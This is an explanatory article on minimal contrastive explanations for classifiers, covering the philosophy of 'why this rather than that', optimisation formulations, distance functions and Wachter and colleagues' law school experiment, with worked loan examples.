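# Minimal contrastive explanations: the smallest change to an input that flips a classifier's decision

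## Contrastive questions and the decisions they explain

A minimal contrastive explanation explains why a classifier made one decision about an input and not another by giving the smallest change to the input that would have produced the other decision. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that uses a case's features to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes. For a loan application, the features might be income, savings and type of employment, and the classes "accept" and "refuse". Minimal contrastive explanations belong to explainable AI, the field concerned with making the output of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions.

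The usual example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine an applicant who is told that she was refused a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with £45,000. This explanation doesn't include a formula or describe how the classifier weighs income against other factors. It would also still be true if £38,000 had been enough. To find the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, the applicant needs a minimal explanation, and "smallest" takes some work to define.

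In a simple example, a lender's classifier uses only two features, income (x1) and savings (x2), each in units of £10,000. It accepts an application when x1 + x2 ≥ 5 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with £20,000 of each is refused, because her application is the point (2, 2) and the sum is only 4. This point is the query instance, the input whose decision needs explaining. On a graph with x1 across and x2 up, the line x1 + x2 = 5 is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. The classifier refuses points below the line and accepts points on or above it. "Accept" is the target class, the decision the applicant wanted, and any input that the classifier accepts is a contrastive instance.

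### Contrastive and factual explanations

Philosophers studied questions of the form "why this rather than that?" before anyone asked them about a classifier. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the fact that one cause can explain an event to one person and fail to explain it to another. Suppose there is a famine in India. If someone asks why it happened this year rather than in other years, the drought is a good answer. If they ask why it happened in India rather than in other countries, a better answer may be that the government failed to build up food reserves. Both are causes of the famine, but which one explains it depends on the contrast in the question.

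Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart on the side of the alternative. He rejects David Lewis's view that it is enough to cite a cause of the event that would not have caused the alternative. Lipton's test case is Smith, who has paresis (a late effect of untreated syphilis), and Jones, who does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it. It passes Lewis's test even when both had it, because Smith's infection could not have caused paresis in Jones.

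Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced computer scientists to this work and to Lipton's terms, in which the fact is what happened and the foil is what did not. His example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Asked why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. The answer changes with the foil. In Miller's table of features, bees and flies both have six legs, so an explanation that tells them apart must cite the stinger or the number of wings.

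Lipton's account requires only that an answer cite a difference that matters, whereas a contrastive instance must change the input enough that the classifier returns the other class. Having eight legs distinguishes spiders from beetles, but the two also differ in their eyes and wings, and Miller notes that six legs are not enough to make an arthropod a beetle.

Miller interprets the research as showing that people always explain an event relative to some alternative, even if they don't state it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) reports, however, that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive, and thinks traditional theories of explanation could account for them even if they were. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions, typically those people ask out of curiosity, have no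 implied alternative. The dispute matters little for a refused loan, because the applicant clearly has an alternative in mind.

Miller also reports Lipton's argument that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. This is a problem when there are only two classes, because "accept" then just means "not refuse", and naming the foil doesn't narrow the question. Choosing one particular accepted input to compare with the query instance does narrow it. Lipton also gives a reason to choose a similar one, which is that when the histories of fact and foil have little in common, it is unclear where to begin. The applicant at (2, 2) differs greatly in both features from an accepted applicant at (9, 7), but she differs from one at (3, 2) only by £10,000 of income, and that difference is the answer. Requiring closeness therefore does more than keep the explanation short,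 since in the two-class case it also narrows the question, as the foil does in other cases.

The other main kind of explanation gives the reasons for the actual decision without comparing it to an alternative. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, calls this a factual explanation. Its toy classifier labels a cup of water "liquid" or "not liquid" from the room temperature T1 and the extra warmth T2 from a heater. With T1 at −10 and T2 at 20, the factual explanation is the rule that the input satisfied, which labels the water "liquid" if T1 + T2 is between 0 and 100. A contrastive explanation would be that lowering T2 to 10 changes the label to "not liquid".

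*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) describes the "why" question as a search for the minimal aspects of an instance that guarantee the decision, and the "why not" question as a search for minimal changes that produce another one. In the loan example, an income of 2 does not by itself guarantee a refusal, since savings of 3 would bring the sum to 5. Savings of 2 do not guarantee it either. The factual explanation therefore has to cite both values, while the contrastive explanation can cite just one: the lender would have accepted the applicant if her income had been 3. Both explanations are true, but the factual one leaves her to work out how far she was from a loan.

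### From deleted words to changed numbers

The idea entered machine learning through advertising. Companies do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so they use classifiers to screen web pages, and someone then has to explain to a publisher why the system blocked a page. A text classifier may have tens of thousands of features, one for each word in its vocabulary, so a list of their weights doesn't usefully explain a decision. Martens and Provost (2011) took up this problem in a working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the class but removing only some of them does not.

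In one of their examples, removing six words from a page that a classifier had labelled as adult content changes the label. Most of the six are what one would expect. "Welcome" is less obvious, but such sites often open with a notice that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Explanations in their tests typically contained about a dozen words, a tiny part of the vocabulary.

Deleting words from a page can show why a classifier labels it objectionable, because the evidence for that label is in the page. Deletion cannot show why a page is labeled harmless, since such a page usually just lacks all the many combinations of words that would have made it objectionable. Martens and Provost set that question aside as a different problem. A loan refusal is closer to this second case. The applicant at (2, 2) has too little of something, so setting her income to zero would not get her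 the loan.

Wachter and colleagues gave the general formulation in 2017. They attribute a classifier's score to the values of certain variables, and state that the score would have been different if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Values can go up as well as down. Among the many true statements of this form, the ideal one changes the values as little as possible. Later authors credit different sources for the idea. State and colleagues say that Wachter and colleagues introduced contrastive explanations to explainable AI, whereas *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* lists Martens and Provost's article first among the sources of the notion. The 2011 working paper came six years before the general formulation, but it covers only documents and only deletions.

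The 2017 paper is partly a legal argument that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and that companies would resist any explanation that exposed their trade secrets. A statement about which inputs would have led to a different outcome avoids the trade secret problem because it doesn't reveal how the classifier works internally. In the paper, such statements are meant to help a person understand why the decision was made, contest it if it was wrong, and change her situation to get a better result next time.

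These purposes do not always call for the same explanation. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's savings as £20,000 when she had £30,000. The contrastive instance (2, 3) then describes her correctly, and she has grounds to contest the refusal. If the record is correct, the same instance is advice to save another £10,000. If changing her age would flip the decision, the explanation may help her understand the decision or complain about it, but she cannot change her age.

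The law has changed since 2017. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. It added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying those systems take effect only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

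### Names, and the trouble with "counterfactual"

Much of the literature calls a contrastive instance a counterfactual, and the explanation built on it a counterfactual explanation. Geibinger and colleagues list "contrastive explanation" and "necessary reason" as other names for the answer to a "why not" question. The related data mining term "inverse classification" fits the procedure, which starts from the desired class and works back to the changes in the input that lead there. Much the same search produces adversarial examples, which are slight changes to an input that make a classifier go wrong.

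State and colleagues avoid the word "counterfactual" because it already has a meaning in the statistical study of causes. In that field, the question of what would have happened if the applicant had earned £10,000 more is about the world, and a correct answer has to account for what else would have been different. She might have saved more, or needed a different job to earn that much. To make a contrastive instance, we just raise one number, hold the other fixed and see what the classifier returns.

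Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that a counterfactual explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still quite wrong about the world. They adapted an idea from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and test this by looking at the nearest possible worlds in which it is false. The 2017 paper changes the condition so that some other fact q explains why a person holds a belief if she would not have held it had q been false. The fact q need not have any real connection with what she believes. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person deserves it. A counterfactual explanation in their sense applies the same condition to a classifier instead of a believer.

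The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophy. Wachter and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance between possible worlds, noting that philosophers have long debated the question without reaching a consensus. They also doubt that the closest world is always the most useful one to describe. Describing several different changes, each fairly small, may help a person more than describing only the smallest.

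### Many inputs flip the decision

Informally, a minimal contrastive explanation for a query instance is an input that the classifier puts in the target class, where no other such input is closer to the query instance. To calculate one, we write this definition as an optimisation problem, but the loan example already shows where the difficulty lies.

Infinitely many inputs would have got the applicant her loan, but some are clearly not the smallest change. The point (9, 7) can be ruled out because (3, 2) requires less income and no extra savings. So can (5, 0), which combines £30,000 more income with £20,000 less in savings, when £10,000 more income would have been enough. The same comparison rules out every accepted input except those on the boundary between (3, 2) and (2, 3).

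The test cannot rank the points along that stretch, because moving from one to another always means less change in one feature and more in the other. The point (3, 2) requires one change of £10,000, and (2.5, 2.5) requires two changes of £5,000. The classifier does not determine whether two small changes are less than one larger one, or whether £10,000 of income counts the same as £10,000 of savings. "The smallest change" does not pick out any one of these points until someone chooses a distance function, a rule d(x, x') that gives the size of the change from x to x'.

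## The optimisation problem

### The constrained form

Once someone has chosen a distance function, finding a minimal contrastive explanation is an optimisation problem. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, states it like this:

minimise d(x, x') over x', subject to f(x') = c

The query instance x, the classifier f and the target class c are fixed, so the only unknown is x'. The objective is to minimise the distance between x and x', subject to the constraint f(x') = c, which requires the classifier to put x' in the target class. Without this constraint, the solution would be x itself, at distance zero. In the loan example, x is (2, 2), c is "accept", and the constraint is that the new income and savings add up to at least 5. If only savings can change, the solution is (2, 3), and the minimum distance is 1, which represents an extra £10,000 in savings.

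Russell's constraint requires a particular class, but many formulations require only a different one. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, look for the nearest input whose prediction differs from the prediction for x. The two problems are the same when there are two classes but can differ when there are three. Suppose the lender passes applications with a sum of at least 4.5 but less than 5 to a loan officer. The nearest input with a different decision then needs only £5,000 more in savings, but the applicant gets a referral instead of a loan. The smallest change that reaches any other class is never larger than the smallest change that reaches a named class, because every input in the named class also counts as a different decision.

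The two constraints also take different forms. Most classifiers with several classes compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. As *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) explains, a named class must outscore every other class, whereas for "any other class" at least one class must outscore the original. With ten classes, the first constraint requires nine conditions to hold together, while the second requires at least one of nine. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) also requires the target class to win by a small margin, so that a tie does not count.

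The search in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) picks the runner-up class at the query instance, changes the input to raise that class's score, and stops as soon as the label changes to any other class. The runner-up may not be the class with the nearest boundary, since its score may rise slowly as the input changes. The paper uses the search only to check whether a nearby change of label is within reach, not to find the smallest change.

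### The penalty form

Wachter and colleagues have no separate constraint. They add a penalty to the distance instead:

min over x', max over λ of λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is a number, such as a risk score, and y' is the target score. The first term is the squared difference between them, weighted by λ. In theory, this is the constrained problem again, with f(x') = y' as the constraint. If x' misses the target, the first term grows without limit as λ increases, so the maximum over λ is infinite. If x' hits the target, the first term is zero for every λ and only the distance remains. The minimising x' is therefore the closest input that hits the target.

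A computer cannot use an infinite λ, so Wachter and colleagues work up to a large one. They fix λ, find the x' that minimises the sum, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target. They repeat this from different random starting values of x' and keep the best result. To minimise the sum, they use gradient descent, which calculates how the sum would respond to a small change in each feature, moves x' slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. Training a neural network works the same way, except that it adjusts the network's weights rather than the data. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

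Later versions often multiply the distance by the weight λ. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives the general form as a loss for missing the target plus λ times one or more penalties, including distance. A small λ there has the same effect as a large λ here.

The loan example shows what happens when λ is finite. Let the score be income plus savings, let the target be 5, and allow only savings to change, by an amount δ. The new score is 4 + δ, which misses the target by δ − 1, so the sum to minimise is

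|δ| + λ(δ − 1)²

For positive δ, the slope of this expression is 1 + 2λ(δ − 1). Setting the slope to zero gives δ = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is positive only when λ is above 1/2. Otherwise the best choice is δ = 0, because the penalty is too weak to justify any change. At λ = 10, δ = 0.95, so the applicant would have £29,500 in savings and the lender would still refuse her. She would be £50 short at λ = 100 and £5 short at λ = 1,000, and she would still be refused at any finite λ.

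This happens because a squared miss shrinks very fast. When δ is 0.95, the squared miss is only 0.0025, and closing the gap would add 0.05 to the distance. Even with the squared miss multiplied by 10, closing the gap would reduce the penalty by only 0.025, half the added distance.

The shortfall also occurs when distance is measured by the squared straight-line length of the change instead of |δ|. For a linear score, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive a formula for the penalty solution under this distance in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. It simplifies to a change of m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²), where m is how far the target is above the current score, w is the vector of feature weights and λ now multiplies the distance. This change raises the score by m‖w‖²/(λ + ‖w‖²), which is less than m whenever λ is positive. If both of the applicant's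 features can change and λ = 0.1, her score rises by 2/2.1, or about 0.952, when she needs 1.

One way around this is to aim past the boundary. With λ = 10 and a target of 5.05, the example gives δ = 1 exactly, but choosing the right overshoot is easy here only because we know the slope of the score. Another way is to penalise |δ − 1| without squaring it. Any λ above 1 then gives δ = 1, but the objective has a sharp corner at the solution. In *FOCUS*, Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019) use a penalty that depends on the decision itself. It equals the model's probability for the original class until the decision flips, then drops to zero, so that only the distance remains to be reduced. In their runs, the average distance grew until every query instance had a contrastive instance, and then began to fall.

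### Russell's criticisms and the case for gradients

Russell's objection starts with the size of λ. For the explanation to be correct, the changed input's score must meet the target to within a very tight tolerance, which requires a large λ. But a large λ makes the search unstable. In the one-feature example, a plain gradient descent step of η times the slope multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by 1 − 2λη. When η is above 1/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and the search diverges. At λ = 1,000, η has to stay below 0.001.

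Russell adds that with more than one feature, a large λ turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. When both income and savings can change, the penalty rises steeply with any step off the line x1 + x2 = 5, while a step along the line may hardly change the objective. A step size small enough for the steep direction makes progress very slow in the flat one. For a neural network, the valley may also bend. Russell compares it to the Rosenbrock or "banana" function, a standard hard case for optimisers.

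His third point concerns distances that add up absolute changes, such as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. The slope of |δ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. An answer that leaves income unchanged sits at such a jump, and gradient descent tends to step back and forth across it without settling. The result will probably contain many small changes that serve no purpose.

Pal and colleagues' tests fit this expectation. They compared their own search method with nine others, including their implementation of Wachter's loop with ten restarts. On a dataset of home-equity borrowers with 23 features, using eight-layer networks, the loop's answers changed a median of 20 features. Reversing about half of those changes would have left the new decision in place. The answers from *DASH* changed a median of two features, yet were about 10 per cent closer to the original inputs.

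Russell keeps the explicit constraint and, for linear classifiers, uses an integer-programming solver, which requires writing the whole classifier as constraints. The main argument for gradient methods is that they require much less. Wachter and colleagues' procedure only has to evaluate the score and its gradient, which standard software already does for very large networks. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output jumps at each threshold, so Lucic and colleagues replaced each threshold with a smooth curve. Their method ran on all 12 of their tree-based models, while a rival based on mixed-integer programming ran on only six because the others were too large for the free version of its solver.

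A method that can run on a model may still miss the minimum. Pal and colleagues' full comparison of ten methods had 9,000 cases, drawn from four datasets, three distance functions and networks of 2 to 32 layers. Wachter's loop returned an answer that flipped the decision and obeyed the constraints in 93 per cent of them. Only 37.5 per cent of all 9,000 cases ended with such an answer within 5 per cent of the shortest distance that any method found. In a quarter of the cases, the loop failed or returned an answer at least 4.8 times as far from the original input as the best one.

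### Local minima and ties

A search can stop at a local minimum, a solution that is closer to the original input than any nearby solution but may not be the closest overall. Suppose another lender looks only at savings. It accepts people with £30,000 or more and, through a scheme for new savers, people with £15,000 or less. It refuses an applicant with £20,000. A search that starts at £40,000 will come down to £30,000 and stop, because the lender would refuse anyone with slightly less, and slightly more would be further from £20,000. This local minimum is £10,000 from the applicant's savings. The global minimum, the closest solution overall, is at £15,000, which is £5,000 away. A search that starts at £10,000 would find it.

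This is why Wachter and colleagues restart from random points. They also suggest giving the person several explanations, one from each local minimum. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which searches for contrastive instances of graphs, describes how plain gradient descent gets trapped close to the original graph, and adds random noise at the start to help it escape. Some of its runs still never flip the label.

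Linear classifiers don't have this problem. Russell points out that the penalty objective is then convex for every λ, so every local minimum is global. He infers that there is only one minimum, and that restarts therefore can't produce different explanations. But several points can share the minimum value. If we measure distance by adding the changes in income and savings, then (3, 2), (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 3) are all at distance 1 from the first applicant, as is every other point between them on the boundary. A complete answer would give the constraints that describe this whole segment, but most programs return only one point from it.

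Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, allow for such ties and study the smallest distance in its own right, calling it explanatory strength. This distance is more stable than the nearest point. At the lender with the savings scheme, someone with £22,400 is nearest to acceptance at £15,000, and someone with £22,600 is nearest at £30,000. They would get opposite advice, although both are £7,400 from acceptance.

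### Proving that nothing is closer

Anyone can check that a contrastive instance is valid by running the classifier on it, but proving that it is minimal requires showing that no closer input gets the target decision. Restarting the search any number of times can't show this, because the next run might find a closer instance.

Karimi and colleagues' method establishes the minimum distance to any chosen accuracy. They write the classifier and the distance as logical formulas and use a solver to check whether any contrastive instance exists within a given distance of x. For the first applicant, with only savings free to change, the answer is yes for distance 1, no for 0.5 and no for 0.75. The minimum is therefore above 0.75 and no higher than 1, and each further check halves this interval. With distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, ten checks locate the minimum to within a thousandth. The guarantee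 comes from the "no" answers, because each one proves that no contrastive instance exists within that distance. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) gets its guarantee in a related way, by computing the least possible distance to each unexplored region and stopping only when none could contain a closer instance than the best one found.

Proving that a change is the smallest possible can take far longer than finding it. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, reported that mixed-integer programming could provide guarantees for neural networks in about the time gradient methods take. Pal and colleagues tested one of that paper's formulations with a limit of 60 seconds per query, measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes. It proved the minimum for 94.5 per cent of queries on two-layer networks, 46.8 per cent on four-layer networks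 and 31.5 per cent on eight-layer networks. On the four-layer networks, it found a contrastive instance for 81 per cent of queries.

Khouna and colleagues argue that proving a change is minimal matters to the people who receive explanations. They cite tests on tree ensembles in which methods without a guarantee regularly returned changes more than ten times larger than necessary. An applicant who needs another £10,000 to get a loan might be told that she needs another £100,000. That amount would get her the loan, but she might give up if she thought it was the smallest change that would. The errors can also vary between applicants, so that one is told to make a nearly minimal change and another a much larger change than the classifier requires.

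A method that doesn't guarantee the smallest change can still come very close to it. On the 1,071 queries where an exact solver had proved the minimum under the same distance, *DASH* came within 5 per cent of that minimum in 99 per cent of cases. Wachter's loop did so in 77 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 99 per cent on one credit dataset to 43 per cent on a dataset of adult incomes. A solver could finish all of these queries within a minute, so the results are weaker evidence about harder queries, whose true minimum is unknown.

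## How the distance function decides the answer

A proof that no closer input gets the target decision holds only for the distance function the solver used, because a different input may be closest under another distance function. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that existing distance-based methods all share one definition and differ only in the distance function they use. The choice of distance function is enough to make their explanations differ.

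### Four measures of change

Suppose a contrastive instance changes one feature by 3, another by 4, and leaves the rest alone. The four usual measures give this change four different sizes:

- The L0 count is the number of features that change, here 2.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.

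L0 counts the features that change and ignores the size of each change, so £10 more in savings counts the same as £1 million more. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a change must double its norm, but doesn't alter the count. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the common names "sparsity" for the count and "proximity" for a norm of the change.

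L1 distance counts each unit of change equally in every feature, so the smallest change that flips a decision is usually confined to the feature where a unit has the most effect. Under L2 distance, changing one feature by 2 counts as much as changing four features by 1 each, so the smallest change tends to be spread over many features. L∞ distance counts only the largest change to any feature. Once one feature has changed by some amount, all the others can change by as much without increasing the distance.

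Researchers have explored L1 more than any other distance, according to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One reason is that L1 tends to change few features, and people find an explanation that changes two numbers easier to read than one that changes twenty. In *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025) chose L2 because they wanted small changes across all features, but they recommend L1 to anyone who wants to change only a few.

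### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of each norm exactly. Suppose the lender now counts income double and accepts an application when 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 7. The applicant at (2, 2) scores 6, so she is 1 point short of the threshold.

In general, let the lender accept when w·x ≥ b, where w holds the weights and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. An applicant below the boundary is short by b − w·x. Pick a direction v whose length is 1 in the chosen norm, and move a distance t along it. Her score rises by t(w·v), so she reaches the boundary when

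t = (b − w·x) / (w·v)

To make t as small as possible, we need the direction that makes w·v as large as possible. The largest value of w·v over all directions of length 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

|w·x − b| / ‖w‖\*

where the absolute value covers points on either side. This short derivation comes from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), but the result is older. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, already used a closed formula for the nearest point on a plane under any norm. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) applies the dual-norm formula to the contrastive instances of linear classifiers.

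It remains to find the dual norms. Under L1, v has a total of 1 to spend across all the features, and it raises the score most by spending everything on the feature with the largest weight. The dual of L1 is therefore L∞. Under L∞, every feature may move by 1, so the score rises by the sum of the absolute weights, and the dual is L1. Under L2 the best direction is that of w itself, and the dual is L2 again. For the new lender, with w = (2, 1) and a shortfall of 1, this gives:

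| Distance | Dual norm of w | Shortest distance | Nearest accepted input | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | £5,000 more income |
| L2 | √5 ≈ 2.236 | about 0.447 | (2.4, 2.2) | £4,000 more income and £2,000 more savings |
| L∞ | 3 | 1/3 | (2⅓, 2⅓) | about £3,333 more of each |

All three pieces of advice are correct and minimal for the same applicant and lender. The distances aren't comparable across rows. The L∞ answer has the smallest listed distance, 1/3, but its L1 distance is 2/3, which is more than the L1 answer's. L0 doesn't single out one answer, because (2.5, 2), (2, 3) and even (9, 2) all reach its minimum of 1.

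These are Lp norms, which add up the pth powers of the absolute changes and take the pth root. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) derives the distance for all Lp norms from Hölder's inequality, by which a change δ can raise the score by at most ‖w‖q‖δ‖p. A change shorter than this distance therefore cannot close the gap.

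At the nearest point, each feature has changed in proportion to its absolute weight raised to the power q − 1, by a lemma that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits to Melachrinoudis. For L2 that power is 1, so income and savings change in the ratio 2 to 1. For p = 1.5 the power is 2, so the ratio is 4 to 1. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, and in the limit only income changes.

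This can also be seen on a graph. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) grows a small ball around the query instance until it touches the boundary. With two features, the L2 ball is a circle, the L∞ ball is a square, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners straight above, below, left and right of the centre. The diamond normally touches the boundary first at a corner, where only one feature has changed.

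The original lender, who accepts when x1 + x2 ≥ 5, is the exception. Both weights are 1, so one side of the diamond lies along the boundary, and all points on the segment from (3, 2) to (2, 3) tie for closest under L1. The closest point under both L2 and L∞ is the segment's midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), at distances of about 0.707 and 0.5 respectively.

The tie also shows that a tiny change in the classifier can completely change the L1 answer. If this lender gave income very slightly more weight than savings, the only L1 answer would be to raise income, whereas slightly more weight on savings would make it to raise savings. These two classifiers would agree on almost every application, and their L2 answers would be nearly the same.

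L∞ has a different weakness, which is that its answers can include irrelevant changes. Suppose the lender also records the applicant's age but gives it zero weight. An L∞ answer can then change her age by as much as the largest other change without increasing the distance, and a solver may well return such an answer.

### Units and scale

So far income and savings have both been in units of £10,000. If the lender with the rule 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 7 records income in units of £1,000 instead, the applicant's income becomes 20 and its weight falls to 0.2. Every decision stays the same, but £5,000 more income is now a change of 5, while £10,000 more savings is still a change of 1, so the L1 answer switches from income to savings.

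The usual remedy is to divide each feature's change by a typical amount for that feature:

d(x, x') = Σ |x_j − x'_j| / s_j

If the units change, the scale s_j changes with them and the ratio stays put. There are three common choices of s_j, all calculated from a dataset of past cases:

- Min-max normalisation uses the range, max(X_j) − min(X_j).
- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
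- The median absolute deviation (MAD) is median(|X_j − median(X_j)|). It takes each case's distance from the median, then the median of those distances.

The range, standard deviation and median absolute deviation (MAD) differ most when a few cases are extreme. For five people with savings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the range is 4, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and the MAD is 1. If the last person has 100 instead of 5, the range becomes 99 and the standard deviation about 39, but the MAD is still 1. A £10,000 change in savings would then count about 25 times less under min-max normalisation, but the same as before under MAD scaling.

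Wachter and colleagues suggested L1 distance, with each feature's change divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), as a sensible first choice to be refined for each task. They wanted a distance that is robust to outliers and favours changing few features. They also wanted a given change to count as smaller in a feature that varies widely between people. This assumes that such features are easier for a person to change, which may not hold for savings, since people's savings may differ widely even though most of them would need years to save another £10,000.

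### The law school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on data about law students. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict a student's average first-year grade from grade-point average (GPA) before law school, score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They chose the data partly because models trained on it pick up a bias against black students.

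The network's output is on a scale where 0 is the average. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to be different for the prediction to be exactly 0. Two of the five had predictions above average, so their contrastive instances describe weaker students. Here are three of the five, with GPA, LSAT and race in that order:

| | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
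| Prediction | 0.54 | −0.77 | −0.57 |
| Original record | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Unnormalised L2 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Same, race clamped | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Normalised L2 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 |
| Same, race clamped | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 |
| L1 with MAD | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |
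| Same, race clamped | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Wachter and colleagues first measured distance with the unscaled squared L2 norm. The search set student 2's race to 0.9 and student 5's to −1.0, which are meaningless because race is coded as 0 or 1. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have ruled out −1.0 but not 0.9, so they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

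With race clamped, the impossible values appeared in the GPAs instead. Student 5 would have needed a GPA of 8.4, and student 2 a GPA of −1.6. The unscaled distance treats a point of GPA and a point on the exam as equal changes, although GPAs span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. A point of GPA also affects the prediction far more than a point on the exam, and minimizing L2 distance makes the largest changes to the features with the most effect per unit.

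The second distance scaled each feature by its standard deviation. After clamping, no student's GPA moved by more than 0.2, and most of the change was in the LSAT score. (The formula in the paper divides the squared change by the standard deviation rather than by its square, so taken literally it would still depend on the units.) L1 distance with MAD scaling left GPA unchanged for all five students. Student 5's explanation was then simply that an LSAT score of 34.9 would have given an average prediction. Leaving out the small change in GPA raised the required LSAT score by less than a point.

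At least one published answer is not the nearest. Without clamping, the L1 answer for student 5 has an exam score of 35.8 and race at 0.1. The clamped answer, 34.9 with race unchanged, is closer in both features. The search method may have left the extra 0.1, because the minimum under an L1 distance tends to lie where the slope of the objective jumps. Russell pointed out this difficulty. Student 2's clamped answer under unscaled L2 also looks wrong. Its squared distance is about 32, but the unclamped answer, with race at 0.9, has a squared distance of about 0.9. An answer with race at exactly 1 should therefore have been available at a squared distance of about 1.

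Under all three distances, the clamped answers for the two black students change their race to white. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's treatment of these students depends on race. The inference works because every change increases the L1 and L2 distances. If race had made no difference, changing it back would have given a closer answer with the same prediction. The inference would fail under L∞, where a needless change can leave the distance the same, and it can fail when the search stops short of the minimum, as it did for student 5.

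They warn against concluding that a network ignores race because a contrastive instance leaves race unchanged. None of the clamped answers for the white students changes race, yet the same network clearly uses it. A contrastive instance reveals only some of the features that a decision depends on. Dependence on race also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a legal justification. They expect statistics on large numbers of decisions to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

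### Categories and mixed data

MAD scaling can lead to division by zero for features like race. Suppose 3 of 10 applicants own a home, coded as 1, and the other 7 don't, coded as 0. The median is 0 and seven of the ten distances from it are 0, so the MAD, which the formula divides by, is also 0. The same happens with any numeric feature that has the same value in more than half the cases, such as a count of past defaults that is zero for most people.

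For 0/1 features, Russell replaces the MAD with the standard deviation times a constant that puts the two on a common scale. The constant should be about 0.674, which is the ratio of the MAD to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. His paper gives the right expression for it but prints the value as 1.48, the reciprocal. Home ownership in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so changing it adds 1/(0.674 × 0.46), or about 3.2, to the distance. Changing a feature that only 1 per cent of applicants have would add about 15. Moving into a rare category therefore adds a lot to the distance, in keeping with the idea that a contrastive instance should resemble real cases.

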